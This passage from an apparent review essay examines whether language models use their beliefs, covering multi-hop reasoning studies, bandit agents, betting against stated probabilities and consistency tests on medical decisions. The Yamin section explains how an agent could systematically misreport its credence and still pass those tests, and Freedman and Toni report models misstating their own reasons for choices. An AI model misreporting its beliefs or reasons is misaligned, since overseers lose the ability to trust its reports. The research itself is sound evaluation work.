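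The library assistant's tendency to rely on the closing time could be masked or missing in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because packing is separate from the glass, while whatever interferes with the assistant's belief is probably part of the model itself. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask one of its dispositions. But Ben's habit is part of Ben, and it still seems natural to say that the habit keeps him from using what he knows.

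### Retrieving a fact

Ben's drive to the bridge was a failure of retrieval. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) studied retrieval in language models by comparing facts that a model must recall with facts printed in its prompt. The researchers used a public database to build questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" and had the models answer without written reasoning. When testing recall, they used a question only if the model could supply each separate fact when asked.

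Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered between 37% and 64% of the two-fact questions from memory. When the prompt contained the facts, all three answered every two-fact question correctly, even though the researchers had replaced the real names with invented ones and mixed in sixteen irrelevant sets of facts. The models could evidently combine two facts of this kind, so their main difficulty was probably recalling the right fact at the right moment.

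These questions mention every connection the model has to follow. They don't test whether a model would think of a fact nobody had raised, which is what Ben failed to do. Poor recall also probably doesn't explain the library booking, because the closing time was already in the assistant's context window.

### Combining facts

Ben failed to combine two beliefs when he didn't realise that his new route went past the cleaner's. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can combine facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They taught models invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". No model could have memorised the answer to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" from its earlier training, because the people and the city were fictional. The researchers created 693 such pairs. They also trained the models on the combined question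 for 450 of them, to teach the models how to combine facts, and used the other 243 as the test.

The four models, which included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the separate facts. They also did well on the combined questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

A further experiment paired each invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and relied on what the model already knew about Scala. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it had combined them perfectly, it would have answered roughly 0.99 × 0.65, or 64%, of the combined questions correctly. It answered about 20% correctly, so it could combine facts without writing anything out first, but not reliably.

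Those models date from 2024. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked a wider range of models about real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions, while Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, correctly answered 60%. On three-step questions, the figures were 3.9% and 34%. The results for Gemini are less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but he allows a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

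The ability seems to develop late in training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models, which had 8 billion weights and were trained on a trillion tokens, correctly answered about half of the very simple two-step questions about birth years. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing, much as noise can make a person lose her train of thought.

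Having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough either. Detkov and colleagues gave models a list of links among 50 to 60 labelled points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a point directly linked to a given one at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. An assistant could therefore have the closing time in its context window and still fail to combine it with another fact. But noticing that six is later than five is much easier than searching a network of links.

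All these experiments made the models answer immediately, without the intermediate steps that people rely on. Someone asked when the director of *Jaws* was born would probably think "Spielberg" before trying to recall a year. A model that fails only when it has to answer immediately may therefore be no worse at using its beliefs than a person who has no time to think.

### Turning a conclusion into a choice

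Gendler reached for her wallet while saying that she didn't have it. A model can similarly work out what to do and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured how often this happened with Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized Google model from 2024. The model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from a set of coloured buttons. Each button gave a random reward that varied around its own average. A player who always presses the button that has given the most on average so far may never discover a better one.

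The upper confidence bound (UCB) method deals with this by scoring each button. The usual formula is m + √(2 ln t / n), where m is the button's average reward so far, n is the number of times the player has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. After 20 presses, a button that has averaged 0.5 over ten presses scores about 1.27. A button that gave a reward of 0.1 on its only press scores about 2.55, so the player tries it again before going back to the first. Any button she has never pressed takes priority over both.

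The researchers told the model to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations gave the right button 87% of the time. Even when the calculations were right, the model usually pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, which the researchers call the greedy choice. They report that it made the greedy choice in 58% of these cases and the correct one in 21%, although their introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.

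The model had just written the correct conclusion, so it hadn't forgotten it or failed to work it out. A habit of choosing familiar, rewarding options is a more likely explanation. In another experiment, the researchers had every button pressed once at the start, and Gemma 2 27B then did almost as well as UCB. They conclude that such models can choose well once they have enough information. But a model that still had the greedy habit would also do better, because once it has tried every button, the best one it has tried is the best one overall.

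Schmied and colleagues did not test the leading models of the time, and Gemma 2 is now old, so their figures are a poor guide to current agents. In the maze study by Okcu and colleagues, which used a 2025 model, the model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs better after it had reasoned than before.

### Evidence that the belief is there

If the assistant believes that the library closes at five and is only failing to use this belief, help that doesn't mention the closing time should improve its bookings. A user could ask it to check that the booking makes sense, let it reason before booking, or ask for a plan in ordinary prose instead of a completed form. An assistant with no information about the closing time, and no way to look it up, would gain little from any of these.

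Greenblatt gave models this kind of help by putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers contained no information about Tesla or the elements, but they let the model do more computation before it answered. Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-step questions rose from 46% to 60%, and Claude Opus 4's rose from 17% to 31%. The models must already have had the facts they used in the extra correct answers. The same is true of the models that Balesni and colleagues trained. The question did not state that Russ had married Hay, but these models could work out where Russ's spouse was born once they could write down the spouse's name.

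The pattern of errors is evidence too. A model that lacks a belief should make errors on both easy and hard tasks that depend on it. If it has the belief but has trouble using it, it should make more errors as the tasks get harder, whichever facts they involve.

Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models on 24 questions that they had to answer without written reasoning. Several were versions of one puzzle, in which a city's airport is named after an inventor and the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Subramani made the puzzle harder by describing the city less directly.

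| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra always solved the version that named Belgrade, so it had the facts about the airport and the element and could combine them. It did worse as the number of steps increased. Its score fell from 62% to 20% when it had to work out that Einstein was born in Ulm, a fact it almost certainly knows. A competence failure would produce this pattern, although Subramani chose these versions because they were especially instructive.

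Greenblatt found a similar drop with a larger set of questions. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled two numbers and added them correctly 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element with that atomic number, it succeeded only 7.3% of the time, although both sets of questions drew on much the same facts.

Researchers could test the library assistant by giving it the hours of ten libraries and setting it easy, moderate and hard tasks about each. If it failed with the same two libraries even on easy tasks, it would probably lack the beliefs about their hours. If it handled all ten on easy tasks and made errors about equally often with each on hard ones, the problem would more likely be its planning. The original booking looks like an easy task, so the assistant's failure there is harder to attribute to a lack of competence.

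### Limits on excuses

Critics can object that nothing would ever refute this verdict. If the assistant books six o'clock, a defender can say it must have overlooked the closing time. If it does so again after a reminder, the defender can say the reminder wasn't clear enough, and if reasoning doesn't help either, that some habit was too strong. With enough such excuses, someone could defend attributing almost any belief to the assistant.

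Schwitzgebel makes the same point about dispositions in general. He suggests, roughly, that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the claim about the disposition useless. A stricter limit is to accept an excuse only if we can specify it independently of the failure and it lets us predict when the believer will use the belief again. The packing around the glass meets both conditions. We can see the packing without dropping the glass, and we can predict that the glass will break more easily once someone removes the packing.

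An excuse that meets these conditions can still be wrong. Suppose an observer thinks the assistant is equally likely to have the belief but overlook it or to lack the belief. She expects a reminder to lead the assistant to correct the booking 80% of the time if it has overlooked the belief, and 10% of the time, by luck, if it lacks the belief. If the reminder works, the odds are eight to one that the assistant has the belief. If the reminder fails, the odds are 4.5 to one (0.9 to 0.2) that the assistant lacks it.

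The possible faults in the library assistant lead to different predictions:

| Suspected fault | What should correct the booking | What would count against this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't retrieve the closing time | A request to check the opening hours, without stating them | It writes "the library closes at five" while planning and still books six |
| It doesn't combine the closing time with the slot | Room to compare the two in writing | It writes that six is too late and still books six |
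| A habit of booking after work overrides its conclusion | A user who works evenings and is free only in the daytime | It books six for her just as often |

Balesni and colleagues tested an explanation of this kind. A model processes text through its layers in order, so if it stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage to Hay, it will identify Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But the two facts should be in the right order by chance about half the time, so this doesn't explain why the models never did better than guessing. The researchers then forced the right order by training earlier layers of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and later layers on the birthplaces. The model still answered at chance, so the order of the facts was not the main problem.

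Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a better explanation for a similar failure in a small model that they trained from scratch on artificial facts and some two-step combinations of them. The model eventually learned to use any of the facts as the first step of a new combination, but it could use a fact as the second step only if that fact had been the second step in a training example.

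The researchers traced this to the upper layers. When the model answered a two-step question, its lower layers correctly identified the item linking the two facts, and the upper layers then had to look up the second fact about that item. They had never learned to do this, because when the model learned single facts, the lower layers had already found the answer and the upper layers only had to turn it into output. Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on the single facts, in the form in which the lower layers would pass them on. The model then did much better on the combinations it had been failing, although the extra training included no two-step questions.

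This explanation meets both conditions, because the researchers found the fault by examining the layers and used it to predict what would correct the failures. The experiment also complicates the test based on patterns of error, since a model can fail repeatedly with particular facts even though it has the information. The facts this model couldn't use as second steps were no harder than the others, and it could use them as first steps.

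A sceptic could say that the extra training gave the model usable beliefs that it had lacked before. This objection doesn't apply to Greenblatt's experiment, because counting to 300 left the models' weights unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues also improved the results by building a model that passes activations through the same layers twice. Subramani says GPT-6 Astra has a looped design of this kind, and he suspects it helps explain Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. He says OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence.

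### Whether a belief can be blocked most of the time

Functionalists allow for occasional failures, but it is less clear that they can accept a belief that something blocks nearly all the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes functionalism as defining a mental state either by its actual and potential causes and effects or by its typical ones. A functionalist who counts potential effects can accept that a belief is present even if it is usually blocked from affecting behavior. An unplugged hard drive still stores files and would supply them if it were plugged in again. Similarly, an assistant could have the belief that the library closes at five and hardly ever use it, as long as the belief would guide the assistant's plans under definite conditions.

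A functionalist who counts only typical effects can defend this view in fewer cases. Lewis's argument about the madman's pain could support attributing the belief to a faulty instance of a model if the same state guided bookings in most other instances, but not if the closing time had no effect on bookings in any instance of any model.

Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, define a state's function by its history, so something can have a function it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, for example, though most never do. A belief could likewise have the function of guiding action even if something nearly always prevented it from doing so. For a language model, the relevant history would include its training. If training had produced and preserved the state only because it helped the model answer questions about opening hours, guiding bookings would not be part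 of its function, and the six o'clock booking would not show that something had blocked that function.

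## Tests that compare stated beliefs with decisions

The library booking is hard to interpret partly because the assistant never said how sure it was of the closing time, and nobody said exactly how bad a wasted trip would be. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking a model for a probability and then offering it a decision with stated payoffs.

### A refused bet

Suppose a model's answer gives a bill a 60% chance of passing, but the model then declines a user's offer of a bet that gains 2 points if the bill passes and loses 1 point if it fails. At 60%, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1, or 0.8 points on average, while declining is worth 0. For a credence of p, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, so a model whose goal is to maximize expected points should accept whenever p is above 1/3.

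Smolin and Wilder use the same figures to ask whether such a refusal is evidence that a model never had a coherent belief. There are other explanations. The model may have reconsidered the bill and reached a credence below 1/3. It may be risk-averse, which *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) defines as accepting a guaranteed payoff smaller than the average payoff of a risky bet. Or it may weigh losses more heavily than gains. If a lost point counts λ times as much as a gained one, the bet is worth 1.2 − 0.4λ, which is negative when λ is above 3. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) describes the risky choices of people and language models with separate parameters for attitude to risk, sensitivity to losses and distortion of probabilities.

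The model could also have learned in training to discourage gambling, made a mistake in the calculation, or refused by chance. A single refusal can't distinguish between these explanations, but further offers can. One useful offer is the opposite bet, which gains 2 points if the bill fails and loses 1 if it passes.

| Possible reason for the refusal | What else the model should do |
|---|---|
| It acts on a credence below 1/3 | Accept the opposite bet |
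| It is averse to risk or loss | Refuse the opposite bet too, but accept either bet at good enough odds |
| It avoids gambling | Refuse at any odds, but act on the same probability when nobody mentions a bet |
| It made a mistake in the calculation | Accept after working through the calculation carefully |
| It chose partly at random | Accept in many repeats of the same conversation |

Only the first explanation implies that the model acted on a different credence from the one it reported.

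### Betting against a stated probability

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues had seven models bet on real events (*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, 2025, later retitled *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*). They used open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have at least $100 billion in revenue in 2027. All the questions had opened after the models' training data ended.

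The researchers measured each model's confidence in two ways. They asked it to state a probability, and they recorded the probability it gave to each letter when asked to answer "T" or "F". They then told the model the market's probability, gave it a limited budget and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. In some runs the goal was to maximise money, and in others it was to maximise the logarithm of money, which makes each extra dollar count for less than the last.

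The model's goal affects how much it should bet but not which side it should take. Suppose the model's credence is 60% and the market's is 40%, so that a ticket paying $1 if the event happens costs 40 cents. To maximise its money on average, the model should spend its whole budget on tickets, since each is worth 60 cents to it. To maximise the average logarithm of its money, it should spend (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or a third of its budget, on the same tickets.

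With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bets than betting nothing would have been. The models might only be bad at deciding how much to bet, so Pal and colleagues also checked which side each model took. In every version of the test, each model's choice of side matched its stated confidence at most 79% of the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini took the wrong side more often than not.

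Risk aversion could explain why a model bets little or nothing, but not why it bets on the wrong side. Chance is also a poor explanation, because the sides a model took under the two goals had a correlation of about 85–90%. Something fairly stable, other than the confidence the researchers had measured, was guiding the bets.

A model might still bet wrongly because it misunderstands how betting works. If its credence in an event is 60% and a ticket costs 80 cents, it should bet against the event even though it thinks the event will probably happen. A model that always bet on the likelier outcome would get this wrong, although it would be using its belief in a crude way. Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet correctly in artificial cases such as a fair coin toss, but that check would not reveal this habit because neither side of a fair coin is likelier.

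In another experiment, the researchers told models that their answers to factual, scientific, mathematical and coding questions were incorrect. A model that uses its confidence should give up an answer more readily when it is less confident in it. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the model always does this, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. The two GPT models, which were among the worst at betting in line with their confidence, were the best at defending answers in line with it. They may be able to use their confidence in some tasks but not in others.

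A model's more accurate reports may not be the ones that guide its actions. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the things she calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. In the later version of the paper, the probabilities that models stated in words had an average calibration error of about 13 percentage points, while those read from the answer tokens had an error of 43. Yet the stated probabilities matched the models' behaviour less well, with an average consistency score of 0.36 against 0.47.

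Pal and colleagues think these results may reflect both poor measures of confidence and real inconsistency in the models. They doubt that a model has one fixed internal confidence that it uses for every decision. They recommend judging measures of confidence partly by how well they match a model's actions. This is sensible, but a researcher who chose the measure that best fit one set of bets would need new decisions to test whether the measured confidence guides the model's actions. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

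### Two conditions on a reported probability

Inferring a model's beliefs from bets with stated payoffs still requires assumptions about how much the model values points. Yamin and colleagues avoid these assumptions by looking for patterns that should hold regardless of the model's preferences. They present their method as a way to apply Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement.

Suppose a model reads patients' records and reports the probability p that each patient has heart disease. In a separate conversation, it reads the same records and chooses an action a for each patient. Let θ be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The first condition is a ⊥ θ | p, which means that once we know the report, the action gives us no further information about whether the patient has the disease.

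For example, imagine 200 patients for whom the model reports a 30% probability of heart disease. It diagnoses the disease in 100 of them, of whom 45 have it, and rules it out in the other 100, of whom 15 have it. Such an agent must, in the paper's words, "know more than they say", because its diagnoses distinguish sicker patients from healthier ones even though it reported the same probability for all of them.

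Risk aversion can't explain such a failure. A cautious model might diagnose every patient to whom it gives a 30% chance of illness, or none of them, but caution doesn't help it tell which of them are ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that the condition also holds for agents who weigh risks and losses unevenly, as psychologists have found that people do.

The second condition is that choices move in step with the reports. If the model can only treat or not treat, its chance of treating should never rise and then fall as the reported probability increases. Yamin and colleagues gave models three options, which were to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. Let u(a, θ) be the value of action a, and let d_a = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), which is how much better the action is when the patient is ill than when she is healthy. Let q_a(p) be the model's chance of taking action a when it reports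 p. Then for any two reports p < p′, the condition is:

Σ q_a(p) × d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) × d_a

Suppose d is 0 for ruling the disease out, 0.4 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. When the model reports a 10% probability of the disease, it rules the disease out 80% of the time and defers 20% of the time, so the sum is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. When it reports 50%, it rules the disease out 20% of the time, defers 50% and diagnoses 30%, so the sum rises, as it should, to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.5. The researchers don't know a model's values for d, so they search for any values that make the sum rise as the reported probability increases, and the model fails only if none exist.

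This is the two-state version of cyclic monotonicity. It does not require the model to have good goals. A hostile model that treated only the patients it thought were healthy would pass, because some values for d are consistent with its choices. A model that treated patients at 20% and 80% but not at 50% would fail.

### Why the two conditions are enough

Yamin and colleagues show that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for a model's behaviour to match that of a near-rational agent who believes the reported probabilities. Such an agent usually favours better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. It chooses each action a with probability q_a, setting these probabilities to maximise Σ q_a × v_a − C(q), where v_a is the action's expected value given the agent's belief and C(q) is a penalty that can make it worthwhile for the agent to vary its choices.

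With one common penalty, C = Σ q_a ln q_a, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(v_a). In the bill example, accepting is worth 0.8 and declining is worth 0, so the agent accepts with probability e^0.8/(e^0.8 + 1), or about 69%. Such an agent would decline nearly a third of the time even if it sincerely believed its 60% report and valued points at face value.

The first condition is necessary because a patient's record affects the choice only through the agent's belief. Once that belief is fixed, any remaining variation in the agent's choices is random and unrelated to which patients are ill.

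To see why the second is necessary, let q and v be the agent's choices and expected values at belief p, and let q′ and v′ be those at a higher belief p′. Write q · v for Σ q_a × v_a. Each set of choices is the best at its own belief, so:

q · v − C(q) ≥ q′ · v − C(q′)

q′ · v′ − C(q′) ≥ q · v′ − C(q)

When we add these, the penalties cancel and leave (q′ − q) · (v′ − v) ≥ 0. The value of each action changes by (p′ − p) × d_a between the two beliefs. Since p′ − p is positive, we can divide by it to get the second condition.

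The conditions are also jointly sufficient. If a model's choices meet the second, a standard result in convex analysis shows that some penalty makes those choices the best ones at each reported probability. Yamin and colleagues allow a slightly wider class of penalties. If the choices also meet the first, the reports explain the whole connection between actions and outcomes. We can then describe an agent who believes the reports and produces the same pattern of reports, actions and outcomes as the model.

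The proof assumes that the agent's values depend only on what it does and whether the patient is ill, not on anything else in the record. Without this restriction, we could explain any behaviour by supposing that the agent likes doing whatever it does to each patient, so no behaviour could fail the test.

### Results on medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks involved heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in young patients. Each model made decisions about 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

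All 16 pairings of model and task failed the first condition. To see how much this mattered, the researchers measured how much better they could predict who was ill from a model's report and action together than from its report alone. In the example of the 200 patients, the best prediction from the report alone is 30% for everyone, with an average squared error of 0.21. Adding the diagnoses lowers the error to about 0.19, an improvement of 11%. In the experiment, the average improvement was 15% for Llama and 5–6% for each of the other models. For several pairings, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive statistical test had detected some dependence in all of them.

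The models did better on the second condition. In nine of the 16 pairings, the sum rose by a clear margin, which meets the strict version of the condition. Six more were compatible with a weaker version, in which the sum may stay level but does not fall. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated the weaker version. In most pairings, a model's decisions followed its reported probabilities but also depended on something the reports left out.

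The missing information need not be a hidden belief. A model that rounded 27% and 33% to 30% could still treat the two patients differently. The model also read each record again when deciding, so it might have noticed a symptom it had overlooked when reporting a probability. Using separate conversations prevents a model from simply matching its decision to its earlier report, but the report and the decision may then come from different instances.

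Passing the tests would not prove that a report is sincere either. Yamin and colleagues warn that a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. For example, an agent might always report half its true credence, saying 30% when it believes 60%. Every report above zero would be false, but the agent would still meet both conditions. Its actions would carry no information beyond its reports, because anyone who knew the rule could double the figures, and its choices would still move in step with the reports.

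The researchers also told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, a rule under which honest reports do best. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question, while Llama's changed considerably more. This is some evidence that GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were not tailoring their reports to the wording of the question. It is weaker evidence that the reports were sincere, since the score might not work as an incentive for a model.

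### One number behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder assume that each answer a model gives is an imperfect sign of an underlying degree of belief, not the belief itself, much as each question on a test is an imperfect sign of what a pupil knows. They asked nine models for 16 responses to each of 500 cases in each of their three subjects: kidney disease, Werewolf and social science experiments.

Three of the 16 responses were judgements of probability, one given as a number and two as multiple-choice answers. The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, and the other 12 put that choice in three forms. In the first, the model had to act if the probability was at least a given threshold. In the second, missing a case counted as r times as bad as a false alarm. In the third, the model could take a bet that gained r points if the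 event had occurred and lost 1 point if it hadn't. For a risk-neutral agent, all three forms have the same threshold, 1/(r + 1). The researchers set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, giving thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

They then looked for a single number z, between 0 and 1, that could account for all 16 responses to a case. Their main model is logit Pr(act) = α + β × logit(z), where Pr(act) is the chance of acting and logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z). Each kind of decision has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely.

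The equation is easier to follow using odds. If a model acts half the time when z is at the stated threshold, its odds of acting are the ratio of the odds of z to the odds of the threshold, raised to the power β. For the bill, z is 0.6, or odds of 1.5, and the threshold is 1/3, or odds of 0.5, so the ratio is 3. If β is 1, the model's odds of accepting are 3 to 1, and it accepts 75% of the time. If β is 3, the odds are 27 to 1, and it accepts about 96% of the time. When β is large, the model almost always acts once its belief is slightly above the threshold.

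Smolin and Wilder estimated these quantities from some of the cases and tested them on others. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. For the more capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for about 60–90% of the variation in the responses. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second underlying number, or allowing a more flexible relationship between z and the decisions, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

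In a harder test, the researchers used the equation to predict kinds of decisions they had not fitted it to. They fitted it to two of the three forms of decision and tested it on the third, such as the bets. They did the same with the three subjects, and then held out a form and a subject together. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. Someone who had seen only how such a model screens patients could therefore use its degree of belief that a player is the werewolf to predict whether it would bet on that player being the werewolf.

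Predictions for weaker models were considerably worse, partly because these models treated equivalent choices differently. They often needed to be more confident to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent threshold. If such a model reports 60% confidence and then refuses a bet, the refusal might be better evidence of how it handles bets than of whether its confidence is really 60%. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make the difference rational. The difference had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined.

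They conclude that even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, but that these may not be probabilities. A weak model might have a rough sense that one patient is at greater risk than another, but turn it into a number differently from how it turns it into a bet. For strong models, the reported number is much closer to the one that explains their decisions.

Smolin and Wilder also applied a version of Yamin and colleagues' first condition. For highly capable models, the decisions contained little information about the true outcome beyond what z already captured, with an average violation below 5% on the study's scale. This result looks better than those in the earlier study, but the test was easier because Smolin and Wilder inferred z from all 16 responses, including the decisions themselves, whereas Yamin and colleagues used only what the model reported.

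### What a sceptic can still say

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Block's look-up machine could pass the same tests if its programmers had been careful enough. An interpretationist would give the results more weight, since on that view having a belief is mostly a matter of being predictable in this way.

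In the blog post *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder writes that predictability isn't enough for belief, and that we can explain anything by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires. He argues that we therefore need a standard for how a rational agent's beliefs and actions should fit together. The single underlying number and the rule that higher belief makes action more likely supply such a standard. A model could easily fail to meet it, and the weaker models often did, so not all behaviour fits some underlying number.

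Another doubt is that a model's answers might agree because each of the 16 prompts repeats the full details of the case, and not because one state guides them all. If two equally competent doctors read the same patient's file, and one estimates the risk of kidney disease while the other decides whether to order a test, their answers will tend to agree. We could infer a number from the first doctor's estimate that predicts the second doctor's decision, even though the first doctor's belief doesn't guide that decision. Likewise, a model might work out each answer from scratch using the same details.

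The branching experiment partly addresses this objection, since answers that followed the same piece of reasoning usually predicted one another better than answers that shared only the case. The sceptic could respond that the shared reasoning is just more text in the prompt. Researchers would have to change a state inside the model and see whether both the estimate and the decision changed to find out whether that state guides both.

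The prompts also asked models to write out their reasoning before answering, so a model could write down an estimate of the probability, compare it with the threshold and then choose. That is a clear case of using a stated belief, at least if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. But the prompts make this easier, because each one states the decision, lists the options and makes it fairly obvious which probability matters. The library assistant had to notice for itself that the closing time was relevant to its booking, and none of these tests measures that ability.

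Longer tasks may therefore give different results. Okcu and colleagues estimated what their maze-solving model believed about the maze and how much it valued each move. The model reported less uncertainty as it approached a decision. But when a particular belief changed, the model's preferred move did not consistently change to match. They conclude that some of the failures probably arose when the model turned information into action, though their measurements can't identify the cause of each one.

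### Reasons and choices

When asked why it recommended a drug, a model might say that safety mattered most. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether such explanations match the factors that predict what a model chooses.

The researchers gave models pairs of imaginary drugs, policies or pieces of software. The drugs had low, medium or high ratings for efficacy, safety, adherence (whether patients keep taking them) and durability. Neither option was better in every respect, so the model had to make a trade-off. It chose one option and named the most important attribute. The researchers tested four fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

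For each model and subject, the researchers used 400 pairs to estimate how much weight the model gave each attribute. They scored low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, and multiplied the difference between the two options by the attribute's weight. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. Drug A has high efficacy and low safety, Drug B has medium efficacy and high safety, and they are otherwise equal. Efficacy contributes 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 in favour of A, and safety contributes 1 × 2 = 2 in favour of B. The method therefore predicts that the model will choose B and identifies safety as the driver, even though the model generally gives efficacy more weight.

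On new pairs, this method correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. But the attribute a model named matched the one the method identified in only 61.0% of cases. Some of the mismatches came from close calls, where the two largest contributions in favour of the chosen option were nearly equal. The named attribute differed from the method's in 42.0% of these cases, compared with 11.0% of cases where one contribution was clearly larger.

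When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label's border, models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of their answers, so they were not naming attributes at random.

Freedman and Toni then removed attributes to see which ones affected the choice. In 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the calculated one, removing the calculated attribute changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. The calculation was therefore a better guide to what affected these choices than the model's own explanation. The explanations were not always entirely made up, though, since the named attribute did affect some of the choices.

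In these cases the model is wrong about its own reasons, but it may still have used its belief about the drugs. It might correctly believe that Drug B is safer, choose it for that reason, and then say that efficacy mattered most. The weights are also closer to desires than to beliefs, because they describe how much a model cares about safety, not how safe it thinks a drug is. Freedman and Toni call these stable local priorities "superficial beliefs" and don't claim to have found beliefs that connect with a model's wider picture of the world.

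### Coherence and use

A model's probabilities can be inconsistent with one another or with its decisions. Herrmann and Levinstein treat the first problem as a failure to meet their coherence requirement and the second as a failure to meet their use requirement. A model can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

Suppose a model reports a 60% chance that a bill will pass and, in another conversation, a 60% chance that it will fail. These reports are incoherent, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%. The model might still act on both of them, paying 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it fails. It would then spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever happened, losing 20 cents because it acted on what it said. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for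 Language Models*, calculated the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against 15 models' forecasts of share prices, and found that it ranged from about 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities reported by the models in their decision tests were consistent with one another. Suppose a model estimates that 30% of patients like the one described have high blood sugar, that half of those have diabetes, and that 10% of the rest do. It should then put the patient's chance of diabetes at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. The models' answers often broke this rule, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. Pal and colleagues found that, for six of their seven models, the probability reported after seeing more of a patient's measurements was a worse guide to the diagnosis than the one reported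 before.

Incoherent reports are weak evidence that a model doesn't use its beliefs, because people's probabilities are often incoherent too, and people still act on them. Coherent reports are equally weak evidence that a model does use its beliefs. A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage shows that an agent whose choices are consistent enough acts as if it had a single set of probabilities, but these need not be the ones it reports. A model could say that the bill has a 60% chance of passing and a 40% chance of failing, and always bet as though the chances were 20% and 80%. Its reports and its bets would each be coherent, but the model would not be betting on the probabilities it reported.

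## Tests that change what a model represents or has been taught

A model's reports and its bets can agree even when no single internal state produces both. To find out whether one does, researchers have to change what the model represents or has been taught and see whether its reports and bets both change. They can edit the model's activations while it runs, or teach it a false fact and see how much of its other behavior changes to match.

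### Information a model has and information it uses

Some of the information in a model's activations may have no effect on what the model does. For example, a probe could correctly read that the library closes at five from activations that have no effect on any booking. Such information is like the needle on a car's fuel gauge, which shows how much petrol is left but does not stop the car if someone pushes it to "empty". *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls this information "epiphenomenal" and argues that researchers learn more by both reading a piece of information and trying to steer with it than by doing either alone.

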